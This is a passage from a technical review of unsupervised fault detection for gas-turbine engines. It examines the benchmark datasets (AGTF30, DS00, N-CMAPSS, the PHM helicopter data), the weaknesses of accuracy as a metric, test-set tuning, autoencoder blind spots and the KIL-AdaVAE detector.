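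These differences matter for a detector such as KIL-AdaVAE, which trains on the unlabelled set. That set includes 1% and 2% losses in turbine efficiency, on either side of the 1.5% loss in the test, but no example of how a damaged low-pressure turbine changes the readings. For a detector trained only on healthy data, all 17 faults are equally new, and whether it detects each one depends on how strongly that fault changes the 13 signals. Arias Chao and colleagues calculate accuracy over both sets together, so a score below 100% doesn't show how a detector did on the nine test faults alone.

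The test makes it hard to separate the effect of a fault's size from the effect of the flight segment, because all three faults in S3, including both in-between sizes, are in the test set. If a detector trained on the unlabelled set misses the 1.5% loss in high-pressure compressor efficiency, the cause could be the unfamiliar size or that its training data had faults only in S1 and S2. If it flags the fault, that could be partly because something about S3 is unfamiliar. The effect of the segment may be small, since the ranges of altitude, Mach number and throttle in S3 all lie inside those of S2. Measuring it would require simulating the same faults in both segments.

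The test also includes no fault in low-pressure turbine efficiency. None of its faults affects two health parameters at once, although real blade damage can.

### One compressor fault in four sizes

For their 2019 experiments with a failing compressor, Arias Chao and colleagues built the dataset DS00, in which the fault varies in size but not in type. One C-MAPSS engine makes 24 flights, each with about 175 snapshots taken above 10,000 feet during climb, cruise and descent. The engine is healthy for the first 20 flights. In the last four, the high-pressure compressor has lost 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of its efficiency, with a different loss on each flight.

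The two smaller fault sizes and 60 healthy snapshots form the unlabelled set, and the two larger sizes form the test set. The detectors in this study train only on healthy data, so all four sizes are unseen. The faulty flights repeat conditions from the healthy ones, as they would if an aircraft kept to its usual routes, so the test doesn't combine new conditions with a new fault.

Results for the four fault sizes are not directly comparable because the snapshots for each size come from different flight conditions. For example, all the snapshots with the 1.5% loss come from below 25,000 feet. If a detector finds the 2% fault but misses the 1.5% one, altitude could be part of the reason.

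### Faults that grow

In both of these datasets, every fault starts at full size. Most wear builds up gradually, though, and airlines want to know how early a detector picks it up. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes N-CMAPSS, the newer C-MAPSS data mentioned earlier, which was made for this kind of question. It follows 128 simulated engines until they fail, including the 30 used by Hsu and colleagues.

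Each engine at first wears at a steady rate. When the total energy that a component has produced or absorbed exceeds a random limit, a fault begins there. After $t$ further flights, the additional loss is roughly

$$e^{a t^b} - 1$$

plus some noise, with $a$ between 0.001 and 0.003 and $b$ between 1.4 and 1.6. While the loss is small, doubling the number of flights nearly triples it. The engine's life ends when it runs out of margin in any of four quantities: the temperature behind the high-pressure turbine, or the distance of the fan or either compressor from a surge, which is a violent breakdown of the airflow.

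The seven failure modes range from a loss in one health parameter to a loss in all ten. The largest group, with 54 engines, has the ten-parameter mode. This mode affects far more of the engine than any AGTF30 fault, so a detector that finds it early may still miss damage confined to one component.

The flight profiles are real but not very varied. They come from 352 recorded flights of a single aircraft, and each engine sticks to one class of flight length. Only 18 of the recordings last between one and three hours. One engine in this short-haul class developed its fault at flight 36, so it must have repeated some of the recordings while still healthy. A detector trained on its early flights would then be tested on exactly the same altitudes, speeds and throttle settings. False alarms are therefore less likely than at an airline, where no two flights are identical.

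The simulated engines also last only up to about 100 flights, while Arias Chao and colleagues note that typical engines last thousands.

### Accuracy and what it hides

The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of healthy readings that a detector flags. The missed-fault rate $m$ is the share of faulty readings that it doesn't flag. Accuracy, the share of all readings that it classifies correctly, combines the two:

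$$A = h(1 - f) + (1 - h)(1 - m)$$

Here $h$ is the share of healthy readings in the test. Researchers choose this share when they build the test, and it can differ greatly from the share in service. Two useless detectors, one that always alarms and one that never does, show how much the choice matters.

| Test | Healthy readings | Accuracy of always alarming | Accuracy of never alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
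| AGTF30 | 500 of about 3,900 | 87% | 13% |
| DS00 | 60 of about 740 | 92% | 8% |

The AGTF30 figures are based on the assumption that each fault lasts exactly 200 seconds. But the study's accuracies and detection rates imply that about 90% of the readings were faulty, so a detector that always signals a fault may score closer to 90%. One of the study's networks raised no false alarms and flagged 84% of the faulty readings, which is useful performance, but its accuracy was 85.5%, lower than that of the detector that always signals a fault.

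On DS00, a random-weight network that used only the ordinary sensor readings had an accuracy of 8.0%, the same as a detector that never raises an alarm. The network may simply have flagged nothing, so scoring below a coin toss doesn't show that it learned the wrong pattern. In airline service, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate if one reading in 10,000 were faulty.

Giving $f$ and $m$ separately avoids the problem if readers check which class a study calls positive. Most studies call faults positive, which makes a false positive a false alarm. The AGTF30 study labels healthy readings 1, the positive class, so its "false negatives" are the false alarms. Every false-negative rate it reports is zero.

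The test produced no false alarms in 500 seconds of healthy readings. Even if those readings were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 43 false alarms in a two-hour flight. Successive seconds of cruise are far from independent, so the evidence is weaker still. The faulty readings have the same weakness, because 200 seconds of one fault in steady flight are closer to one observation than to 200.

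The two rates also depend on the threshold. *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* (2022) describes the usual engineering approach, in which the user sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate and the best detector is the one that catches the most faults within that limit. Few comparisons in this field do this. More often, each detector gets its threshold from its own percentile or margin, so one that catches more faults may just have a more sensitive setting.

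### Counting the flights before an alarm

Detection delay, the number of flights between the start of a fault and the alarm, makes sense only for faults that last many flights. DS00 and AGTF30 can't be used to measure it, and a detector that waits for three consecutive flights would never raise an alarm on a 200-second fault. N-CMAPSS can be used because the simulation records the flight on which each fault begins. For a real engine, the start would have to be estimated from later inspections.

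An average detection delay should be reported with the number of missed faults and the false-alarm rate, because the delay alone can make a worse detector look better. Suppose one detector finds nine faults after 10 flights each and a tenth after 40, for an average of 13 flights. A second detector finds the same nine equally fast but never finds the tenth. If the average covers only detected faults, the second detector's average is 10 flights, so it looks faster although it is worse. A detector that always alarms has no delay, but it also alarms on every healthy flight.

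Detection delays in N-CMAPSS also don't translate directly into airline flights. Its engines last no more than 100 flights, so a delay of 15 flights is at least 15% of an engine's life. An engine that wears over thousands of flights might take many more flights to reach the same performance loss, but those flights would be a smaller part of its life.

### Real readings from helicopter engines

The PHM Society, a professional body for engineers who work on machine health, released data from real engines for a competition in 2024. Romano, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating The Health of Helicopter Turbine Engines*, who entered it, describe how it worked. The readings come from seven helicopter engines of the same model. Four engines supplied the training data, more than 740,000 readings, and the organisers withheld the other three for testing. Competitors had to say whether each reading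 was healthy or faulty and estimate the torque margin, which compares the measured torque $T$ with the torque that the design calls for in the same conditions:

$$\text{torque margin} = 100 \times \frac{T_{\text{measured}} - T_{\text{target}}}{T_{\text{target}}}$$

An engine with a strongly negative margin is usually faulty, but the ranges for healthy and faulty engines overlap. The labels don't include which component is damaged, so they can be used to test whether a detector finds real faults, but not whether it detects a new size of a familiar fault better than a fault in a new component.

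Sánchez and colleagues trained and tested their helicopter autoencoder, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, on readings from the competition's training set. They kept a random 10% of the readings for testing and trained the autoencoder on the healthy readings from the rest. It compresses seven signals into three numbers. They also trained ordinary classifiers using the fault labels, and the best was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

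| Detector | Faulty readings caught | Flagged readings that were faulty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no fault labels | 88.6% | 81.8% | 87.6% |
| Random forest, with fault labels | 99.95% | 99.93% | 99.95% |

About 40% of the readings are faulty, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 60%. The autoencoder clearly does better. Sánchez and colleagues report that the faults it missed tended to be small or to affect one sensor with little influence on the score. The faults it caught mostly changed several signals at once.

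Precision, the share of flagged readings that were really faulty, depends on how common faults are in the test data. The autoencoder's precision is 82%. In 1,000 test readings, about 400 are faulty, and the autoencoder flags 354 of them. At 82% precision, it also flags about 79 of the 600 healthy readings, a false-alarm rate of 13%. This is close to the 15% expected from a threshold at the 85th percentile of healthy scores.

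Sánchez and colleagues consider it more typical of service for only 1% of readings to be faulty. At that level, out of 10,000 readings, the same detector would flag 89 of the 100 faulty ones and about 1,300 healthy ones. Its precision would fall to about 6%, even though its error rates had not changed.

The random split is a more serious weakness. Readings from the same four engines are in both the training and the test data, and some may be only moments apart, so a test reading can have a near-copy in the training set. This helps the random forest in particular. If some engines were mostly healthy and others mostly faulty, a detector could also do well by recognising the engine instead of the fault. The organisers shuffled the readings and removed the engine identifiers, so outsiders can't easily split the data by engine. They also can't measure detection delay, because they don't know the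 original order of the readings.

Romano and colleagues found that a random split can favor a classifier that does worse on withheld engines. They trained two types of neural network to classify the readings. On a random 20% of the training data, a network with several hidden layers did better than one with a single layer of 32 neurons. On withheld engines, the system with the smaller network scored 0.937 out of 1, and the system with the deeper network scored 0.854. The score also covers the torque estimates, so it isn't a detection rate, but both systems used the same torque model and differed only in the classifier.

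A model can still score well on engines withheld from training. *Estimating the health of turbine engine*, another entry in the competition, combined machine learning with engineering knowledge and scored above 0.99 on both the test and the final validation data. Its title refers to the relation between torque margin and density altitude, a measure of how thin the air is. Such a physical relation is more likely to hold for a new engine than a pattern found in four particular engines.

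### Settings chosen on the test faults

Developers have to choose a detector's settings, such as the size of the network, the length of the code and the threshold. Healthy data can show which settings rebuild healthy readings well, but not which ones catch faults. If developers try several settings and keep the one that scores best on the test, the test faults influence the detector even though they were never in the training data. The score is then likely to be higher than the detector would get on faults that nobody has looked at.

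Results from the helicopter competition suggest how much repeated testing can inflate a score. Teams could submit results on the test data once a day and see their score the next morning. Romano and colleagues picked the combination with the highest test score, 0.937, and it scored 0.849 on the final validation data, which each team could use only once. Some of the 0.088 drop may come from a different mix of engines rather than from overfitting to the test data.

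Arias Chao and colleagues, who tuned the support vector machine on the test data in the compressor study, did something similar in the AGTF30 study. For one baseline, a variational autoencoder, they set the weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty to 5 because it gave the highest detection accuracy. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 improved the baseline's accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.4%, but it improved that of a related autoencoder, which draws its random codes differently, from 93.7% to 98.6%. An airline could not have worked out from healthy data that it should choose 5.

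Sánchez and colleagues say they set their threshold without fault labels. They also say the 85th percentile "worked well", which is hard to judge without labels.

A fairer procedure is to tune on some types of fault and test on others. With the AGTF30 data, researchers could choose all the settings using the eight faults in the unlabelled set, fix them, and then run the detector once on the other nine. The low-pressure turbine fault would then not have been used either to train the detector or to choose its settings.

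### Healthy records from the tested engine

DS00 and AGTF30 each use the same simulated engine for the training data and the faults, so these tests can't measure how many false alarms differences between engines would cause. N-CMAPSS has engines with different initial wear, but Hsu and colleagues look for faults in later flights of the same 30 engines that supplied their training data. The detection task that Arias Chao and colleagues propose for N-CMAPSS also starts with healthy data from the engine being tested.

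Using an engine's own healthy records as a baseline is fair in a test because an airline can do the same. *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (2024) gives two grounds for treating records as healthy: an inspection has confirmed it, or the engine is new and has had little time to wear. Either would give an airline a baseline for each engine. The test result then applies only to engines with such a baseline, not to an engine that joins the fleet after training or one that returns from an overhaul with new parts and a different normal state.

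The length of the healthy period also matters. N-CMAPSS labels every flight before the fault as healthy, and *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) uses these labels to train an operating-condition model as its baseline. A model trained on an engine's flights right up to the start of its fault learns how worn that engine was just before the fault. An airline could not train a model this way because it would not know that the fault was about to begin. The same paper also studies a bridge that has no healthy labels, and treats roughly the first 10% of each record as healthy. This is closer to what an airline could do, as is the fixed 16-flight period used by Hsu and colleagues.

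### Simulation without sensor noise

Arias Chao and colleagues added no noise to the AGTF30 readings, reasoning that the recorded flight inputs are already noisy. But input noise affects the data differently from sensor noise. If the recorded Mach number is slightly too high, the simulator calculates temperatures and pressures that match the recorded value exactly. The relation between operating conditions and readings stays perfect, so a network can learn it very precisely. In a real engine, the temperatures would depend on the true speed, the recorded speed would be slightly wrong, and each thermometer would add its own error. Small faults are easier to find in the simulation because there is less scatter in the healthy readings to hide them.

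DS00 has no sensor noise either, although small random changes in the health parameters make its healthy readings less regular. N-CMAPSS has sensor noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 65 decibels. If this ratio is relative to the full reading, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06% of the reading, or 0.4 K for a compressor outlet at 792 K. A 0.5% loss in compressor efficiency would raise that temperature by about 2.5 K, several times the noise.

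Arias Chao and colleagues had no real measurements for setting the noise level, so they chose one in line with published figures for modern engines. This random noise largely averages out over a flight, but a thermometer that had drifted by 2 K could produce readings much like those from a worn compressor. A test without drifting sensors can't show how often this would cause a false alarm.

### How rarely researchers test outside the training data

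A test in which both the fault and the healthy conditions differ from the training data would be closer to what happens in service. Such tests are uncommon even where they would be most relevant. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies that build physical knowledge into models of machine health. Researchers add this knowledge partly because purely data-driven models often fail on data unlike their training data. Yet the review found that studies almost never aim directly at good performance on data outside the training distribution. The studies consistently report better predictions than those of conventional models, but Braun and colleagues conclude that the evidence for some of the other claimed benefits is insufficient.

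The review covers one family of methods, and most of its cases are batteries and bearings, so it is only indirect evidence about aircraft engines. It does include a 2024 diesel-engine study in which Singh and colleagues combined a physical engine model with a neural network. Their model handled engine speeds and operating conditions outside its training data better than a purely data-driven model did, and it raised fewer false alarms. However, all three types of fault were in the training data, so the study did not test the model on new faults.

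*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) uses N-CMAPSS to test predictions of how many flights an aircraft engine has left, and includes out-of-distribution data. The tests examined whether a model becomes less certain when its input is unfamiliar, and no method was clearly best in every situation. A similar measure of uncertainty could warn engineers that an anomaly detector's high score comes from conditions it has not learned. But remaining-life models train on engines that have already failed, so the benchmark doesn't show how well this would work for a detector trained only on healthy engines.

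## Detecting faults in parts of the engine that never failed in the training data

A detector can find turbine damage without any record of a damaged turbine, because physics determines how the damage changes the readings, whether or not it has happened before. For small faults the relation is nearly linear, and Simon and Rinehart (2015), in *Sensor Selection for Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation and Gas Path Fault Diagnostics*, describe it with a matrix. If $\Delta\theta$ lists the changes in the health parameters and $\Delta x$ lists the resulting shifts in the sensor readings, then

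$$\Delta x = J\,\Delta\theta + e$$

where $e$ is sensor noise. Each column of the sensitivity matrix $J$ shows how far every reading moves when one health parameter changes by 1%. In the column for high-pressure compressor efficiency, for example, the entry for the compressor outlet temperature is the 5 K from the earlier example. The entries vary with altitude, speed and throttle, and they hold only for small changes.

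A detector trained only on healthy data learns how the readings vary in a healthy engine, not $J$, so it can detect a fault only if the shift $J\Delta\theta$ differs from that variation.

### The visible part of a fault

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which has no curved functions in its layers. As Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain, a fully trained one keeps the directions in which its training data vary most and discards the rest. If $P$ is the projection onto those healthy directions, a fault leaves the residual

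$$r^{\text{AE}} = (I - P)\,(J\Delta\theta + e)$$

Suppose an engine has two sensors, and opening the throttle raises both readings equally. Healthy readings then vary along the direction (1, 1). An autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructs any shift in that direction perfectly, so its reconstruction error contains only the part of a shift at right angles to (1, 1).

| Shift caused by the fault | Length of the shift | Autoencoder residual | Operating-condition residual |
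|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The shift (1, −1) is fully visible because no healthy throttle setting raises one reading and lowers the other. The shift (1, 0.8) looks almost exactly like the effect of opening the throttle slightly. The autoencoder reconstructs 1.27 of its total length of 1.28 and leaves a residual of 0.14, which sensor noise could easily hide.

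An operating-condition model recovers the rest of the shift by predicting both readings from the recorded throttle position. The fault hasn't changed the throttle position, so the whole shift of 1.28 remains in the residual. This works only if the recorded conditions explain the healthy variation. If some healthy engines give higher readings on both sensors under the same recorded conditions, that difference also stays in the residual, and a fault along (1, 1) is again hard to recognise.

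Giving the autoencoder the throttle position as a third input helps, but less. With the inputs on a common scale, healthy data vary along (1, 1, 1) and the fault shifts the inputs by (1, 0.8, 0). The residual is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), with a length of 0.75. This is about five times the 0.14 obtained with two inputs, but only a little more than half the length of the shift.

The comparison by Hsu and colleagues is consistent with this. With the combined score, their operating-condition model raised the alarm an average of 24.2 flights after the fault began, compared with 33.4 for their autoencoder. Both missed the same fan fault. But the operating-condition model's advantage may depend on the score, because across all their tests Hsu and colleagues judge the two models about equally good at detection.

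### Nonlinear autoencoders

Autoencoders used in practice are nonlinear, which removes some of these blind spots and creates others. Bouman and Heskes proved that a linear autoencoder reconstructs some readings perfectly, no matter how far they are from the training data. They then trained small nonlinear autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions outside the data where the reconstruction was nearly perfect. In one case, the reconstruction error in such a region was lower than for much of the normal data.

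The problem was worst with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further away no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. The autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues uses these units. Smooth sigmoid units extrapolated less, but they left a region of low error between two clusters of normal data. An autoencoder trained on climb and cruise data could have a similar region between those two flight phases.

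Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for an input that it would wrongly accept. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether such failures occurred depended on the random starting weights, and they sometimes appeared or disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Healthy data alone can't show whether a particular network has them, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them.

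Their examples prove that such inputs exist, but not that a damaged engine would produce one. Engineers could investigate this with a simulator by lowering each health parameter in turn, running the simulated readings through the detector, and measuring how much of each shift remains in the residual. If the simulator is accurate, this would reveal which components have faults that are hard to detect, before any of those components had failed.

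### Using the code instead of the residual

KIL-AdaVAE, the semi-supervised detector that Arias Chao and colleagues tested on the AGTF30 data, uses a one-class network to score its autoencoder's code rather than the residuals. The autoencoder also trains on unlabelled records that contain faults, so it learns to reconstruct those faults and their residuals become small.

An autoencoder trained only on healthy data has nearly opposite blind spots in its code and its residual. In the two-sensor example, the code is the position along (1, 1). The fault (1, −1) is fully visible in the residual but leaves the code unchanged. The fault (1, 0.8) moves the code by 1.27, but perhaps only to where it would be in a healthy engine at a wider throttle. A nonlinear code needn't behave this neatly, but it still has fewer numbers than the readings, so many different readings share one code.

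Training on unlabelled faults can reduce this problem. If some training records contain the fault (1, −1), the autoencoder can't rebuild them well from a position along (1, 1) alone. It has to use another number in its code for the new direction, and the one-class network can then respond to changes in that direction.

### Training KIL-AdaVAE

The name stands for "knowledge induced variational autoencoder with adaptive sampling", and the "knowledge" is that some records are healthy. Training has two stages, followed by a clustering step that sorts the faults.

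The first stage trains a variational autoencoder that compresses the 13 AGTF30 signals into eight numbers. Its training data are the labelled healthy readings and the whole unlabelled set. An ordinary variational autoencoder would push all the codes towards one standard normal cloud, which would mix faulty readings with healthy ones. Arias Chao and colleagues therefore add a second Kullback–Leibler penalty that applies only to labelled healthy readings. If $L$ is the ordinary loss and $K$ is the penalty, training minimises

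$$L_{\text{KIL}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{all}}(L) + \gamma \operatorname{mean}_{\text{healthy}}(K)$$

The weight $\gamma$ equals the number of signals, 13. For a labelled healthy reading, moving one mean of the code to 2 adds 26 to the loss, in addition to the ordinary penalty of 2. The codes of healthy readings therefore stay close to the centre, while those of faulty readings can move away for a fairly small penalty if that helps the decoder to reconstruct the readings. The software draws healthy readings repeatedly until it has as many as the whole training set contains, so that both terms cover the same number of readings.

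The other change is in the random draw. A standard variational autoencoder uses $c_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, and KIL-AdaVAE replaces this with

$$c_j = \mu_j + \alpha \log(\sigma_j^2)\,\varepsilon_j$$

where $\alpha$ is half the number of code dimensions, or 4. The penalty is smallest when $\sigma_j$ is 1. In the standard version, noise with a standard deviation of 1 then blurs the code, but in the new version the logarithm is zero and the noise disappears. At $\sigma_j = 0.9$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.84, and at 0.5 it has one of 5.5. The network can satisfy the penalty and still pass a precise code to the decoder.

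With the penalty weight at 5 and only healthy training data, the reconstruction error fell from 0.240 with standard sampling to 0.0008 with the new sampling. However, the formula for the penalty still assumes the old noise, so the loss is no longer a proper bound on the probability of the data. Arias Chao and colleagues leave a corrected formula to future work.

The second stage trains the one-class network only on the codes of labelled healthy readings. The paper's text sets the threshold using the same percentile and margin as the compressor study, but its step-by-step algorithm uses the 99.99th percentile with no margin. With only about 600 validation readings, the two thresholds differ mainly by the margin.

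Finally, a clustering algorithm called OPTICS groups the codes of the unlabelled and test readings. It finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions, so the user doesn't have to specify how many kinds of fault there are.

### Results on the AGTF30 faults

Arias Chao and colleagues compared KIL-AdaVAE with nine other models on the 17 AGTF30 faults. The table gives averages over ten runs. There are 18 true groups, one for each fault and one for healthy operation. Adjusted mutual information measures how well the clusters match those groups, from 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one.

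| Model | Autoencoder's training data | Accuracy | Faulty readings flagged | Clusters found | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class network on the signals | no autoencoder | 85.5% | 84.0% | 17 | 0.90 |
| Plain autoencoder | healthy | 68.9% | 65.6% | 14 | 0.75 |
| Random-weight network | healthy | 65.7% | not given | 3 | not given |
| Variational autoencoder | healthy | 93.3% | 92.7% | 18 | 0.91 |
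| Same, penalty weight 5 | healthy | 93.4% | 92.6% | 18 | 0.88 |
| Same, penalty weight 5 and new sampling | healthy | 98.6% | 98.5% | 18 | 0.90 |
| Variational autoencoder | healthy and unlabelled | 37.8% | 31.1% | 16 | 0.78 |
| Same, new sampling | healthy and unlabelled | 93.7% | 93.1% | 17 | 0.88 |
| Same, extra healthy penalty | healthy and unlabelled | 90.1% | 89.1% | 18 | 0.92 |
| KIL-AdaVAE, with both changes | healthy and unlabelled | 100.0% | 100.0% | 18 | 0.92 |

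The plain autoencoder did worse than no autoencoder, as one would expect if its code had discarded some of the directions in which faults move the readings. The random-weight network's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points between runs, so a single good run would be weak evidence that it performs well.

Adding only unlabelled data to the standard variational autoencoder cut the share of faulty readings flagged from 92.7% to 31.1%, probably because the ordinary penalty pulled the codes for faulty readings in among those for healthy ones. Used alone, the extra healthy penalty raised the share to 89.1% and the new sampling raised it to 93.1%. Only the two together beat the best model trained on healthy data alone.

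KIL-AdaVAE was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best healthy-only model, but that model used the penalty weight that worked best on the test faults. Against the healthy-only model with a weight of 1, the gain would be 6.3 points. The healthy-only model's accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 98.6% across the four weights tested, while KIL-AdaVAE's stayed between 99.0% and 100% as $\gamma$ varied between 10 and 17. An airline that can't tune its detector on real faults might value this stability more than an extra percentage point of accuracy.

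The lack of false alarms in the 500 healthy seconds is weaker evidence for KIL-AdaVAE than for the healthy-only models, because KIL-AdaVAE's autoencoder trained on those seconds as part of the unlabelled set.

### The low-pressure turbine fault

The paper gives no results for individual faults, but the totals partly show how well faults were detected in the low-pressure turbine, the component absent from the unlabelled set. KIL-AdaVAE flagged every faulty reading, including all those with the 1% loss in the turbine's flow capacity.

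The best healthy-only model also detected most readings with the low-pressure turbine fault. It missed 1.5% of about 3,400 faulty readings, or roughly 50. Each fault lasts about 200 readings, so even if all the misses came from the turbine fault, the model would still have flagged about three-quarters of that fault's readings. Training on unlabelled faults in other components can therefore have helped detect at most another quarter of them, and perhaps none. The standard variational autoencoder missed about 250 faulty readings, so it could have missed the turbine fault entirely.

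Some benefit probably carries over between components. The unlabelled faults involve six health parameters. At most nine of the 13 signals can respond to a fault, because altitude, Mach number, throttle and ambient pressure don't depend on the engine's health. If the engine were linear and the six fault directions were linearly independent, a random new direction in the nine-dimensional space would have on average two-thirds of its squared length in the subspace they span. An encoder that had learned those six directions would probably respond to a turbine fault as well. Whether it would respond strongly enough depends on the turbine's column in $J$.

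Training on unlabelled data that contains faults can also make a model worse at detecting new ones. The standard variational autoencoder trained on unlabelled data missed about 2,340 faulty readings. Only about 1,600 readings in the unlabelled set were faulty, so it must have missed at least 740 of the roughly 1,800 faulty readings in the test set, including faults it had never trained on.

A direct test would be to remove every fault in one component from the unlabelled set, retrain the model, and compare its results on that component with those of the healthy-only model. Repeating this for each component would show where training on faults in the other components improves detection. The AGTF30 data are public and would allow this test for four of the five components. The fifth, the low-pressure turbine, is already absent from the unlabelled set and has only one simulated fault.

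*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test in which a model trains on several machines and then diagnoses one it has never encountered. Its accuracy at naming the fault was below 50% in every case but one, where it was 63%. Its accuracy at separating healthy from faulty readings was generally between 60% and 90%. Part of this gap arises because a guess between two answers is right more often than a guess among many. Even the accuracy at separating healthy from faulty readings was far below the perfect AGTF30 score, which was achieved with 10,000 seconds of healthy data from the same engine.

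### What the clusters represent

KIL-AdaVAE and three models trained only on healthy data all found the correct number of clusters. KIL-AdaVAE's adjusted mutual information was 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the standard variational autoencoder and 0.77 for clustering the raw signals. Nearly all of the improvement over raw signals was therefore possible without training on unlabelled faults.

The clustering task also has separate groups, among its 17, for a 1% and a 2% loss in the same health parameter. An algorithm scores well by separating the two, but a mechanic would prefer one group for the damaged part. Each fault comes from a single stretch of about 200 seconds, and readings within a stretch share their flight conditions. A stricter test would include the same fault on two different flights and check that both ended up in one cluster.

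Fu, Disanayaka Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes*, group whole engine histories instead of single readings. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model with no fixed number of groups. It assigns the groups shares of the population by breaking pieces off a stick of length 1:

$$\pi_k = \beta_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1}(1-\beta_i)$$

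Each fraction $\beta_k$ is random, and some of the stick always remains for a failure mode that has not yet occurred. If a new engine's history fits none of the existing groups well, the model can create a new group. Fu and colleagues use the groups to improve predictions of remaining life, and they assume that one failure mode dominates each engine's whole life. The method learns from engines that have already failed, so it would help more with the second case of a new fault than with the first.

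Both methods group similar records into unlabeled clusters, so someone still has to inspect an engine to find out which part each cluster represents.

### Why isolation is harder than detection

Fault isolation, which means working out which component or signal a fault comes from, is harder than detection partly because one fault disturbs many signals. In the compressor study, Arias Chao and colleagues gave an autoencoder the differences (residuals) between the measured readings and those of a simulated healthy engine. A loss of high-pressure compressor efficiency disturbed five of these residuals. The compressor's own outlet temperature was only the third most abnormal, after the temperatures at the low-pressure and high-pressure turbine outlets, so looking for the fault where the residual was largest would have led to the wrong part of the engine.

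Arias Chao and colleagues call this smearing. Some of it is physical, because the turbines run hotter. Some can come from the autoencoder, as in the example with a throttle input, where the largest residual, −0.6, is the throttle's. An operating-condition model avoids the smearing caused by the autoencoder, and Hsu and colleagues found its residuals easier to interpret by component than the autoencoder's. Both models still show the physical smearing, though a physics model calibrated to the engine can help trace it back to the compressor.

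Different faults can also produce similar readings. Suppose that fault A shifts two sensors by (1, 0.8) and fault B shifts them by (1, 0.7), and that each sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With an operating-condition model, either shift is more than 12 times the noise, so detection is almost certain. But the two shifts differ by only 0.1. Simon and Rinehart approximate the chance of mistaking one fault for another as

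$$p = \Phi(-D/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two shifts. Here $D$ is 1, so about 31% of cases of fault A would look more like fault B, even if the size of the fault were known.

### Matching a fault to a simulated signature

Isolating a fault without past examples requires some other source of information about what each fault looks like. Simon and Rinehart take the expected shifts from a simulator. For each candidate fault $k$, with simulated shift $j_k$, they find the magnitude that best explains the residual $r$:

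$$\hat f_k = \frac{j_k^\top R^{-1} r}{j_k^\top R^{-1} j_k}$$

The matrix $R$ is the covariance of the sensor noise, and it gives noisy sensors less weight. The method then chooses the fault that best explains the sensor readings. That fault need not have occurred in service, but it must be on the method's list of possible faults.

The tests covered eight faults in a C-MAPSS model, one for each of the five rotating components and three in the fuel and air controls. With six sensors and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the method detected and correctly named 88.4% of the faults. Adding a thermometer at the high-pressure compressor inlet raised this to 92.6%, and using all ten available sensors raised it only to 93.6%.

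The simulated conditions are favourable because the engine model is linear and runs at a single operating point, and only one fault occurs at a time. Each component fault also changes efficiency and flow capacity in a fixed ratio. The compressor fault, for example, is always a 1% loss in efficiency with a 2% loss in flow capacity. Real damage with a different ratio would shift the readings in a different direction and might match a fault in another component better.

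### Recovering all ten health parameters

If several components can wear at once, the task becomes the inverse problem of working out which health parameters caused the readings. The engine simulated by Leyli-Abadi and colleagues has ten health parameters but only seven sensor readings. In a linear model, at least three independent combinations of changes in these parameters would leave every reading the same at a given operating condition, so a detector that uses only those readings could not find them.

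Leyli-Abadi and colleagues measured how accurately different methods estimate component health despite this. They trained some of the models on the true health parameters, which the simulator provides. A neural network that uses only the current readings had an average error of 17%. A gated recurrent unit, which also uses earlier readings, had an average error of 14%. Earlier readings help because a component's health usually changes slowly, so they rule out some of the health states that fit the current readings.

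A Kalman filter did about as well, with an error of 15%. It keeps a running estimate of the engine's health, uses a model of the engine to predict the next readings, and corrects the estimate when the measurements differ from the prediction. Here the model was the same simulator that had produced the data, so the filter's errors can't come from an inaccurate engine model. Its estimate drifted over time, and it had trouble after maintenance, when the engine's health improved suddenly.

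The errors were largest for both parameters of the low-pressure turbine and one parameter of the low-pressure compressor. For the gated recurrent unit, they were between 22% and 28%, compared with 4% for the easiest parameter. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues explain that the low-pressure turbine sits at the end of the gas path, where the flow carries the effects of everything upstream. The low-pressure compressor is hard to separate from the fan. The low-pressure turbine is also the component that was new in the AGTF30 test. Its fault could be detected there, but would probably have been much harder to attribute to the turbine.

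Leyli-Abadi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on sensor readings alone, then used health labels to translate its encoding into the ten parameters. It did worse, with an average error of 29% and a correlation of 0.88 with the true values for every parameter. These uniform results suggest that the encoding captured how worn the engine was overall but little about where the wear was. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues likewise conclude that such features are too coarse to attribute damage to components.

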